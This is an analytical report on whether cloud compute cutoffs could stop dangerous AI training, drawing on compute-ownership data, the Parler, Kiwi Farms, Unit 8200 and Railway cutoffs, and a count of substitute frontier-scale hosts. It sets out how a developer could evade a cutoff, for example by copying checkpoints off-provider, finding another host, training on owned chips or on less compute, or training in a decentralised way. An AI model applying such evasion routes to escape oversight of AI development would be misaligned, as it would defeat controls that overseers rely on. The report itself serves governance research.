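# Whether cutting off cloud computing could stop dangerous AI training or deployment

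## What a cloud cutoff is and what it would have to achieve

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. The customer runs programs on machines in someone else's data centre and pays by the hour or under a contract of several years. Most developers of the largest AI models work this way, since such models need tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Computing power is known in the field as "compute", and a compute provider is any firm that rents it out for AI. A cloud cutoff happens when a compute provider refuses, suspends or ends a customer's access to its machines, by its own choice or under government order. Because so many developers rent their compute, a cutoff might halt AI work that has become dangerous, but a determined customer could look for another provider, buy chips, or make do with fewer of them.

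### Renting, leasing and owning

The largest owners of data centres, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that they held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta keeps most of its capacity for itself. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer and smaller firms whose main business is renting out AI chips. H100-equivalents (H100e) are a common unit for comparing chips of different speeds. One H100e is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, as 2.3 million H100e.

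A developer can rent machines on demand or reserve them for months, and the largest developers lease whole clusters for their exclusive use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The alternative is an owned cluster, a large group of AI chips that the developer owns and operates. This is still unusual among companies that only do AI. According to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, and Anthropic used about 1.2 million, but both owned very little of the hardware. The exception was xAI, which owned most of its machines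 before SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, both competitors.

### Training and inference

During training, a model learns from a large body of data. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. A cutoff disrupts training and inference in different ways.

A frontier-scale training run is one about as large as the largest known at the time. During training, thousands of chips work on one model at once and continually exchange results, so developers want them in one place with fast links between them. The total number of operations is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed actually achieved, and the running time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, with the chips at 34% of peak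 speed. This is on the high side, because at the H100's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, just under 10^15 operations a second, closer to 40,000 chips would be enough. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the size assumed in the worked examples, would therefore need roughly 190,000 to 300,000 H100s for 90 days.

During a training run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model and the optimiser's state (the running record that the training procedure needs to continue). Training can resume from a checkpoint, so a developer who keeps one outside the provider's cloud loses access to the machines in a cutoff but keeps most of the work.

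A developer that loses half its machines can still serve about half its users, because inference runs on many separate copies of the model, but a training run that loses its cluster stops. A large developer could also move chips from inference to training if it were willing to lose the revenue. OpenAI, for example, divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI. Such a company could not move all its inference chips, however. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that when a cloud firm runs a developer's model for the cloud firm's own customers, the developer may have no operational control over the machines.

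### Landlord, investor and rival

Cloud firms have also invested in AI developers that use their services. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. In return, the cloud firms received, to varying degrees, equity, a share of revenue, consultation and exclusivity rights, and a promise that the developer would spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. All three cloud firms also build their own AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its cloud providers might prioritize their own models, including in access to computing capacity.

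These ties make a cutoff more painful for the developer and also less likely. The FTC staff found that the contracts and the technical work of moving can make it harder for a developer to change clouds. Software written for one make of chip does not necessarily run on another, and at the time the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design were available only through those firms' clouds (Anthropic has since planned to buy Google's chips outright). A developer that lost access would therefore have a good deal to rebuild. But the cloud provider would also damage its own investment and lose a very large customer. Anthropic, for example, has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon up to April 2036. If the provider sells a competing model, people may also suspect that it cut off the developer for commercial reasons rather than for safety.

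### The case for enforcement through providers

Heim and colleagues point out that governments were writing rules for AI developers without good means of detecting violations, while compute providers already held much of the relevant information for billing and maintenance. Their model is finance, where the state makes banks check their customers and stop illicit payments. They assign compute providers four roles. Providers would act as securers, who protect models and data from theft; record keepers, who retain information on who used how much compute; verifiers, who check a customer's identity and whether its workload is what it claims; and enforcers, who restrict or end access. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which would require providers to verify who their customers are and, in some proposals, to report very large uses, fall under record keeping and verification.

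Enforcement can take milder forms than full denial. A provider could refuse a training run above a certain size until the developer shows that it has notified the government or obtained approval. It could also slow a customer's access while approvals are pending, reduce the amount of compute, turn off only the workload that causes concern, or impose a fine. The most severe response is to deny the customer all service and report the customer to the authorities. A provider can do much of this under its own terms of service, without any new law.

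Heim and colleagues rate closing a customer's account as technically highly feasible, because the provider controls its machines both physically and through management software. Even when a customer leases bare servers and runs all the software on them, the provider still controls the network. Singling out a dangerous model is much harder, since the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data, which it does not normally do without permission or legal compulsion. A cutoff therefore affects everything in the account.

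The paper claims only that denial prevents a customer from developing or deploying certain systems "with that provider". It also describes three ways around denial. A customer may split its work among several providers, a developer may run its own data centre and so have nobody independent to check it, and a business may move to a country with laxer rules. The paper gives good reason to think that splitting a run to avoid notice would be difficult. If each new generation of models takes about ten times the compute of the last, and providers must report any run a little larger than today's, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share of the run below the limit, and few providers have that much capacity to offer. However, this argument applies only to developers who need to hide a run. A developer whom one provider has openly refused needs only one other provider that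 knows about the run and agrees to host it.

### The chain that has to hold

For a cutoff to stop a project, five things must be true together:

- someone notices that the work is dangerous;
- the provider acts;
- no substitute host accepts the customer;
- the actor owns too little hardware to finish alone;
- the actor cannot shrink the work to fit the hardware that remains.

Stopping a project here means that the actor never completes the dangerous work, or completes it too late for it to matter. Anything less is a delay. The five conditions are hard to meet together. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time. In practice they are not independent. For instance, a government order to every provider in a country would both make the actor's provider act and keep other domestic providers from taking its place.

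A cloud provider won't cut off a dangerous workload it doesn't know about. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were 95% accurate at distinguishing among AI workloads from ten model architectures, but warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in commercial use. Such methods can identify the kind and size of a workload but not whether it is dangerous. A provider would probably have to learn that from safety tests, an incident, a whistleblower or an intelligence service. If it finds out only after training has finished, the developer can copy the model elsewhere, and a cutoff then affects only the model's deployment on the provider's machines.

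A provider that notices dangerous activity may still hesitate, or choose a milder measure than a cutoff. Halving a customer's chips roughly doubles the time a training run takes but doesn't change the result. Weeks of warnings and negotiation also give the customer time to copy its checkpoints and sign with another provider.

If another host accepts the developer, the cutoff delays the work for as long as it takes to find that host, agree on a contract, wait for free chips and adapt software to them. Free capacity matters more than total capacity. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, but other customers are using that compute. FTC staff noted reports from 2023 of developers who waited months for servers with AI chips. A host can, however, displace smaller customers if the newcomer pays enough.

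If a developer owns some of its hardware, a cloud cutoff may only delay its training run. With a tenth of the chips, a 90-day run would take about 900 days, provided the model fits on them. A commercial developer would probably give up, since competitors would overtake it long before the run finished, but a patient actor who wants to reach a fixed level of capability might continue.

Training with less compute is perhaps the most troubling way around a cutoff. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that compute suits governance because outsiders can detect it, withhold it and measure it. It concedes that these advantages weaken as better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. Some specialised models never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, or about 60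 H100s running for 90 days at the rate given above. No plausible cutoff would keep 60 chips from a determined buyer. The paper responds that the most capable general models still need the most compute, so the few leading developers can still be governed through it. An actor who cannot reduce the compute needed may instead try decentralised training, which means training one model on machines at many sites joined by ordinary internet links, to gather more capacity than any single host could supply.

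### Four kinds of determined actor

How much of the chain holds depends on who is trying to get around it.

A rich commercial developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic owns little hardware, and its runs are too large to hide or to shrink without falling behind, so it meets those conditions for a cutoff well. It is less certain that its provider would act against a company in which it has invested, or that other hosts would turn down the business. Even if other hosts were willing, the developer might not find enough capacity to replace what it lost. Anthropic has warned investors that its remaining sites would not necessarily cover the loss of one large facility, according to *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, an article from the Greek outlet Newsbeast. If a rich developer has its own cluster, only a government could cut it off.

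A developer backed by a foreign state can turn to hosts at home that answer to that state. The main example today is a Chinese company, which would lose only the capacity it rents from American providers if they refused to serve it. It can also hide behind other firms' names. Its computing power is limited by how much hardware it can get. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites a highly uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. Smuggling on that scale falls well short of the millions of chips needed to significantly narrow the gap with the American hyperscalers. The same piece finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

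Hardly any of the conditions for an effective cutoff hold for a small group with a copied or open-weight model. Open weights are model parameters published for anyone to download and run, so the group doesn't have to pay for the original training. It needs only inference, perhaps with a little further training, and can rent a few machines almost anywhere or buy them. The oversight that Heim and colleagues propose would not detect the group, because it deliberately excludes small customers. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A cutoff can still limit how many copies the group runs at once.

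A cutoff would most threaten a mid-sized firm that has money but no chips or data centre of its own. No state will host it, and a provider loses little by dropping it. To train a large model, it needs thousands of chips in one place, and in a shortage it waits behind bigger customers. But a neocloud can fill an order of that size, and a training run below frontier scale leaves more room to economise on compute. Whether a cutoff stops this firm therefore depends almost entirely on whether another host will accept it as a customer.

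## What happened when cloud and hosting firms cut off determined customers

Hosting firms have dropped customers for years, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and some of those customers fought hard to stay online. Four cutoffs since 2021 are documented well enough to trace what happened to the customer afterwards. The customers were an Israeli intelligence unit that had seven weeks' warning, a social network, a harassment forum, and a software company that had no warning.

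### Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, since 2022. Intelligence sources said the unit turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure to hold a whole population's calls (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). Leaked documents put 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Azure servers in the Netherlands, but it remained unclear whether all of this data belonged to Unit 8200, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*.

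Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and acted on 25 September, fifty days after the article. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees from the company's president, Brad Smith, confirmed that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions of a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services. Smith wrote that the reviewers used only Microsoft's own business records and never opened the customer's files. He thanked the Guardian, because Microsoft had relied on its reporting to learn what the customer was doing, and some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

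The evidence about the data's move is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after the August article, weeks before Microsoft cut anything off. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays a figure of up to 8,000 terabytes for the amount of data. The destination is less certain still. The Decoder wrote that the Guardian's sources described a planned transfer to Amazon Web Services, while JNS, a news agency, described a move that had reportedly already happened. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, mentions a planned transfer to "a competing cloud platform" but attributes this to public reporting.

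It is also unclear how long the cutoff impaired the unit, or whether it did at all. Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data beforehand, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, and Berger quotes their claim that the army's operations suffered no damage. Officials would probably say this whether or not it was true, but the timing makes it believable. A link running at 100 gigabits a second carries 8,000 terabytes in about a week, and the unit had seven weeks. An AI developer would need far less time to save its work. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 15 terabytes, at roughly 15 bytes per parameter including the optimiser's state, and the same link could transfer it in twenty minutes.

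In December 2025 an activist group complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Microsoft had helped with the move by removing evidence of the surveillance from European data centres. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the complaint relies on claims by Microsoft employees. Microsoft replied that its customers own their data, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft slapped with EU complaint over alleged storage of Israeli surveillance data*. Whether or not the allegation is true, cloud storage normally works that way, and a customer under review can usually keep downloading its files. A provider that wanted to stop a project would therefore have to freeze the account before asking questions.

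Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from May 2026, cites estimates that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in the preceding months, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. Amazon and Google won Israel's government cloud tender in 2021, and Globes adds that their contracts are believed to make it difficult for them to cancel. If so, the ministry now relies more on suppliers that would find it harder than Microsoft did to cut it off.

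### Parler

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, rented its servers from Amazon Web Services. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon told Parler that it was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence and that its account would be suspended in about a day, at the end of 10 January. The site went offline that night. Its chief executive, John Matze, had said that rebuilding might take up to a week, but it took five weeks. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to resume hosting Parler, and the site returned on 15 February on servers from SkySilk, a small Californian host.

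Parler was offline for those five weeks just as Twitter's ban on Trump was sending people to look for an alternative. Apple and Google, which had removed the app from their stores within days of Amazon's decision, kept it out for longer. Apple let it back in May 2021, after Parler agreed to filter more posts in the iPhone version, and Google did so in September 2022. Parler could replace a web host without changing its rules much, but it accepted more filtering on the iPhone because there was no practical substitute for Apple's store at the time.

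### Kiwi Farms

Many more firms refused to serve Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members track and harass individuals, often transgender or disabled people. In August 2022, police went to a Canadian activist's home after a member falsely reported murders, and she began a public campaign to make the forum's suppliers drop it. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) studied the aftermath in *No Easy Way Out*. They had been collecting the forum's public posts for years, and their data include 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users from January 2013 to the end of 2022. To track where people went during the outages, they added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, 4.6 million posts from its main rival, and estimates of traffic to its six web addresses.

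Cloudflare, which protected the forum from floods of junk traffic meant to knock it offline, withdrew on 3 September, and posting fell by about a fifth. The forum moved to a Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, which dropped it on 5 September, and then to DiamWall, which dropped it on 15 September. By 18 September all of the forum's addresses were down, including the one on the dark web. It came back on 27 September and ran until 23 October, when Zayo, a company that carries internet traffic between other networks, blocked it. It returned on 30 October and had only one serious interruption in the rest of the year. In the eight weeks after Cloudflare withdrew, the forum was unreachable for about two weeks in total.

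By the end, the owner had moved the forum to a hosting company he founded and had used open-source software to build his own filter against junk traffic.

Vu and colleagues compared daily activity before and after 3 September, over the six months from July to December. Posts, threads, active users and traffic all fell by about half. The effect size for posts (Cliff's delta) was −0.89, where −1 would mean that every day after the cutoff had fewer posts than every day before it. The two silent weeks in the later period lower the figure slightly, but posting was still at about half its old level once the forum was running steadily again. The forum regained its earlier level of activity at some point after the study period, although by mid-2023 it had moved mainly to the dark web and its ordinary site was unstable. The researchers had no data on offline harassment, so they could not tell whether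 the forum's victims were any safer.

The most active users were much more likely to stay than casual users. About 9% of users had written 80% of the posts before the cutoff. Roughly half of this core stayed and kept posting almost as often, at about three posts a day, down from three and a half. About 87% of casual users left, and nearly 1,500 newcomers joined.

The forum struggled most when a supplier had few competitors. Between 2014 and 2019, hundreds of small server-rental firms banned it, with no visible effect on its activity. In 2022, it was blocked, at least intermittently, by four of the Tier-1 networks, the roughly 15 companies that can reach every other network without paying for passage. It had to find routes through others. In May 2023, Harica, one of only two authorities that issue certificates for dark-web sites, announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates and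 gave it three days to find a replacement. Harica postponed the decision the next day, after being told in a message how few alternatives the forum had. Suppliers with few competitors may hesitate to refuse service because their refusal does more harm.

### Railway

On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud mistakenly suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other firms' software and was not defying anyone, as part of an automated action that affected many customers. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) dates the suspension to 22:20 UTC and the return of access to 22:29, though its timeline puts the first alarms ten minutes before the suspension. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage.

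After Railway got its account back, it still had to recover its disks, network and machines at Google separately, because the machines had stopped and the disks were inaccessible. The disks were ready shortly before midnight. Traffic resumed at 01:38, the dashboard and programming interface were working by 04:00, and Railway counts the outage as over at 06:14, about eight hours after it began. During the recovery, the code-hosting site GitHub limited Railway's requests because the restarted systems were sending so many at once, which blocked logins and builds for a time.

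Railway also ran customers' software on Amazon's cloud and on its own machines. That software kept running, but within the hour nobody could reach it. The servers that direct incoming traffic relied on a system hosted at Google for the list of where each customer's program was running. Traffic to Amazon's cloud and Railway's machines continued only until the servers' temporary copy of that list expired. An AI developer might also rely on a second cloud and its own hardware to survive a cutoff, but one overlooked dependency made Railway's unreachable for hours. A developer that trains on several clouds could have the same weakness if its job scheduler or login system runs on only one of them.

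At least one Railway customer moved to Azure straight away, according to InfoQ. Railway decided to spread its databases across Amazon's cloud and its own machines and to keep Google only as a backup.

### What the next host had to supply

None of these customers needed 100,000 linked AI chips. Unit 8200 needed by far the most capacity, but its 11,500 terabytes would fit on fewer than 600 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, before spare copies. Kiwi Farms ran on equipment that one determined man could manage. The cases are therefore evidence about whether other hosts are willing to take a customer that one host has refused. They provide almost no evidence about the effect of scarcity, which matters for a frontier-scale run because very few sites are large enough for one.

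These cases suggest that one provider's refusal is unlikely to stop a determined customer, because another may be willing to take it. Unit 8200 had reportedly identified a new host before Microsoft acted. Parler took five weeks to find one and rebuild. Kiwi Farms took eight weeks to become stable after a series of firms acted against it, and it eventually became its own host. A well-funded AI developer would be a more attractive customer than a harassment forum, although a host that knew why the last provider had dropped the developer might worry about being blamed for what the developer did next. Among AI developers, a mid-sized firm with money but no chips is closest to these cases, since many providers could fill its order.

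A cutoff also hurts services that depend on an audience more than it hurts training runs, which have none. Parler and Kiwi Farms needed an audience, and part of an audience leaves during an outage. A company that sells access to its model has the same problem, since its customers can switch to a competitor within hours. If the people behind a dangerous training project resemble the core users of Kiwi Farms more than its casual visitors, most of them will still be there when the project regains computing power.

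Failed cutoffs also lead customers to depend less on companies that might drop them. Railway is moving its essential systems out of any single company's control, the owner of Kiwi Farms learned to do without outside protection, and the Israeli ministry appears to have shifted to suppliers that are less free to leave. Berger expects other security agencies to become more cautious about relying on private firms, particularly foreign ones. A provider that cuts off an AI developer too early, or over something minor, may have no leverage left when the danger is serious.

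### Customers who gave up

All four customers survived, which is partly why so much is known about them. A company that shuts down a project after a refusal has little reason to publish an incident report, and researchers can't collect new data from a forum that has closed. Vu and colleagues left one of Kiwi Farms' smaller rivals out of their study because it had vanished, for whatever reason, in mid-2022 with fewer than 30,000 posts. They also mention that Cloudflare's action inadvertently brought down a neo-Nazi group in New Zealand that shared Kiwi Farms' host. Small groups like these can disappear almost unnoticed, so cutoffs may succeed more often than the famous cases suggest.

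The cases are also somewhat biased in the other direction, because a customer who moves to a new host over a weekend doesn't make the news either. The study only briefly mentions the hundreds of server-rental firms that banned Kiwi Farms before 2020. Four cases chosen because they were well documented cannot show how often cutoffs work.

The missing cases matter less for determined actors, since many of the customers who gave up were presumably not very determined. But determination is hard to judge in advance, and it depends on how much each new attempt costs. Parler could pay its staff through five weeks without a product, which a poorer company might not have managed. Vu and colleagues attribute much of Kiwi Farms' resilience to its owner's technical skill and persistence. They doubt that going after service providers one by one will work unless the authorities can also arrest, restrain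 or deter the people who keep a site running.

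## How many providers could host a frontier training run that another had refused

Suppose a cloud provider has just refused to host a developer's planned training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The developer has money and a working training program, but no chips of its own. It needs another firm that has enough chips in one place, rents them out, has them free, and is willing to take this customer. Public data allow a fairly good count of the firms with enough chips, but there is only indirect evidence about which firms have chips free or would take the customer.

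### The size of the run

If each H100 runs at 40% of its 16-bit speed of about 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish the run in about 145 days. With 300,000 chips, the run takes about 48 days. The chip's rated speed at 8-bit precision is twice as high, 1,979 trillion operations a second according to Epoch AI, so training at 8-bit precision could at best halve these times.

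The figure of 5 × 10^26 is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A year later it was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of. Companies now disclose little, so there may have been larger ones. Epoch has limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, and it labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, as speculative. But growth may also have slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, on general data, while companies used their compute for reasoning methods and experiments with training recipes.

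From 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models grew about fivefold a year. If the largest run had kept growing at that pace after Grok 4, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026, which would take 500,000 H100s 145 days. Far fewer providers could host a run of that size.

### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so fewer were running, about 16 million H100e if the lag was three months and about 12 million if it was six. The five hyperscalers' share had risen from 63% in early 2024 to 71%. Google held about a quarter of the world total, or roughly five million H100e, much of it in chips it designed. Meta owned about 2.3 million. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about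 852,000, and xAI had about 550,000.

Epoch divides the revenue of Nvidia and other chip sellers by estimated prices to get the number of chips, then allocates the chips to buyers. For the hyperscalers, it relies on analysts' estimates, Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, and each company's capital spending. It runs the model thousands of times with different plausible inputs and reports the median. The estimate for CoreWeave has a narrow 90% interval, 811,000 to 866,000, because CoreWeave has published chip counts and power capacity. Oracle's is much less certain because Epoch found only one outside estimate of Oracle's purchases, for 2024. The unit, H100e, is also imperfect because it is based on rated speeds and ignores differences in memory and software. These errors are too small to cast doubt on whether Google or Microsoft has 100,000 chips, but they could matter for a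 neocloud near that number.

Epoch's May article estimated that the five best-resourced frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch's September update gives median estimates for each of them, which add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That would be 38% of the total if 16 million H100e were running, or 51% if chips were installed more slowly and only 12 million were running.

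Epoch's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, but its records of individual data centres are newer. Globaia (2026), which republishes those records, puts the combined capacity of the tracked sites at 13.9 million H100e at the start of September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that month that its sites covered 44% of the world's AI compute. The two figures suggest a world total of about 32 million H100e. A refused developer that needed a cluster of 100,000 H100e would therefore need only about 0.3% of the world total, but it would need those chips together.

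### From owners to possible hosts

The table shows roughly how many firms remain after each condition, for a cluster that would finish the run in about 145 days and for one that would take 48. The table leaves out Chinese firms, which would add few hosts. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, so it is near the lower threshold.

| Condition | 100,000 H100e | 300,000 H100e |
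|---|---|---|
| Owns that many chips | 9 to about 20 | 7 to about 10 |
| Has them at one site or closely linked sites | 8 to 12 | 6 or 7 |
| Rents to outsiders and is not the firm that refused | 6 to 10 | 4 or 5 |
| Has them free within six months | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Would accept this customer | 0 to 3 | 0 or 1 |

According to public evidence, nine firms own at least 100,000 H100e: the five hyperscalers, SpaceX, CoreWeave, the neocloud Fluidstack, and Tesla, which told investors it had 120,000 in September 2025. It is harder to establish how many other neoclouds own that many. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 had fewer than about 852,000 H100e in total, and at most eight could have had 100,000 each. Neoclouds have grown quickly since then, and there are more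 in Asia and the Gulf, so a total of about 20 owners is plausible.

Far fewer providers are known to have enough chips in one place. Epoch AI's site records from June 2026 list 24 data centres outside China with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Google owned seven, Meta and Microsoft four each, Amazon three, SpaceX two, and Oracle, CoreWeave and Fluidstack one each. DayOne runs the remaining site, in Malaysia, and the owner of its chips is undisclosed. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX owned the seven sites with at least 300,000 H100e.

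Epoch's records cover less than half of the world's AI compute, so they probably miss some large sites. The upper figure of 12 also allows for G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose first large site was due in December 2026, and for undisclosed owners, who may be firms already counted.

The site estimates can also be badly wrong. Epoch infers much of a site's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Fluidstack's site, at 110,000 H100e in June, could therefore easily have been below 100,000, although Epoch expected it to reach 270,000 by the end of October. Converting power to chips adds more error. Between June and September, the estimate for an Alibaba site at Zhangbei fell from 130,000 H100e to 32,000. The lower figure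 is based on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market.

A large site isn't always one large cluster. Epoch counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as a single data centre, whether or not a network joins them, and several customers may share it. But some companies can train across neighbouring sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes groups of Google campuses around Omaha and Columbus as part of this trend. Three of Google's sites in and around Omaha together held about 380,000 H100e in June, so Google could pass the higher threshold there as well as at its largest single site, in Oklahoma.

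Meta has no cloud division, which leaves seven of the named firms, or six if one of them is the provider that refused. The wider rental market has many more providers. *GPU Cloud Reviews*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 85 and puts 37 of them in its four recommended tiers. CoreWeave is alone in the top tier. Oracle, Microsoft's Azure, Fluidstack, Nebius and Crusoe are in the second, and Google and Amazon are in the third. SemiAnalysis has since updated these ratings, which measure qualities such as security, networking and support, not whether a provider has 100,000 chips to rent. A developer who needed a few thousand chips could choose from dozens of competent hosts, but the developer in this example has six to ten.

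The number may be even lower. Amazon's largest sites run on its own Trainium chips and Google's run mainly on its TPUs, so a developer whose software was written for Nvidia chips would first have to adapt it.

### Finding free chips

Almost every site of the necessary size already has a user. Epoch names a user for all of the 24 data centres except CoreWeave's in Denton, Texas, and DayOne's in Malaysia. Anthropic uses Amazon's three and OpenAI uses Oracle's. The two exceptions may also be full, since Epoch may not know who their tenants are.

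Market evidence also suggests that little computing capacity is available. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Asianet Newsable reported that in August Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said its computing capacity was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Nvidia, which sells the chips, benefits if investors believe this, but the higher prices support her claim. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically draw 60–80% of their full power on average, partly because some machines sit idle or are under maintenance. But this unused capacity is scattered across machines that other customers have already reserved.

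A refused developer is therefore more likely to find room in new buildings. A cluster of 100,000 H100e needs about 40,000 of Nvidia's latest chips and 90 megawatts for its computing equipment. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts in the last quarter of 2025, almost enough for three such clusters. It also said it had installed more than 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 125,000 H100e, within weeks of getting access to a finished data centre. A host could have the developer's cluster ready quickly if it had a powered building available. Otherwise, the wait could be well over a year, since even the fastest large projects take up to two years to go from empty land to operation.

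New capacity is often sold before it is built. Asianet Newsable reports that lenders have traditionally required a single customer to guarantee most of a data centre's capacity before they finance it. Nvidia has begun to ease this requirement by promising to pay for part of a facility's capacity if nobody else does, in return for a share of the rent above the guaranteed amount. A neocloud with such a guarantee can build before signing a large tenant, so it may have chips available for an unexpected customer. There is no public figure for how much capacity these deals leave uncommitted.

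The developer's budget also affects whether it can find a host. The run takes about five months on 100,000 H100s, or 350 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, a price Epoch used for 2025, that is about $700 million, or about $900 million after a 30% rise. But a host with a full order book has little reason to rent out a whole cluster for such a short time. It may want a commitment of several years, and three years of the same cluster would cost $5.3 billion at $2 an hour. A large AI company could afford that contract, but most mid-sized firms could not.

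More providers could host the run if the developer were willing to use 50,000 chips and wait about 290 days. For example, Globaia's copy of the records lists a Nebius site in New Jersey with about 57,000 H100e, although Microsoft probably uses that site.

A reasonable lower estimate is that no firm could offer 100,000 H100e within six months, because order books are full. The upper estimate of four firms assumes that several fast-growing hosts have an unsold building, or that they delay or move smaller customers. Large blocks sometimes become available unexpectedly. SpaceX built Colossus 1, which has nearly 300,000 H100e, for its own models, then rented all of it to Anthropic.

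### Would any of them say yes?

No provider has publicly said whether it would accept an AI developer that another provider had refused on safety grounds. Earlier customers that were cut off, such as Parler and Kiwi Farms, found new hosts, but they needed far less equipment and could choose among many more firms.

The rent would tempt a neocloud more than a hyperscaler. At $700 million, it would equal about 14% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion. It would be a minor contract for Google, which spent about $90 billion on capital projects that year. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX also train their own models and might be glad to see a competitor delayed, though rivalry hasn't stopped SpaceX from making deals with Anthropic and Google. Oracle, CoreWeave and Fluidstack have less of this conflict of interest, but they depend on a few very large tenants, who might object to the new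 customer.

If each provider with spare capacity had an independent 50% chance of accepting the training run, the developer would find a host 50% of the time with one such provider, 75% with two and 94% with four. But the decisions would probably not be independent. Evidence alarming enough to make one provider refuse might also alarm the others, and then having more providers with spare capacity would help the developer much less. A refusal over a narrow contractual dispute would worry other providers less.

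### Scarcity now and growth later

During a chip shortage, a refused developer may find no chips to rent, and a host that can fill its machines with other customers loses almost nothing by turning it away. Both effects would weaken if supply caught up with demand. Nvidia expects its supply to remain short through its 2028 fiscal year, which ends around January 2028. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, predicts that in two years buyers will be able to acquire a neocloud for less than its valuation in today's funding rounds. A neocloud with large debts and unrented capacity would find it hard to refuse any customer that could pay.

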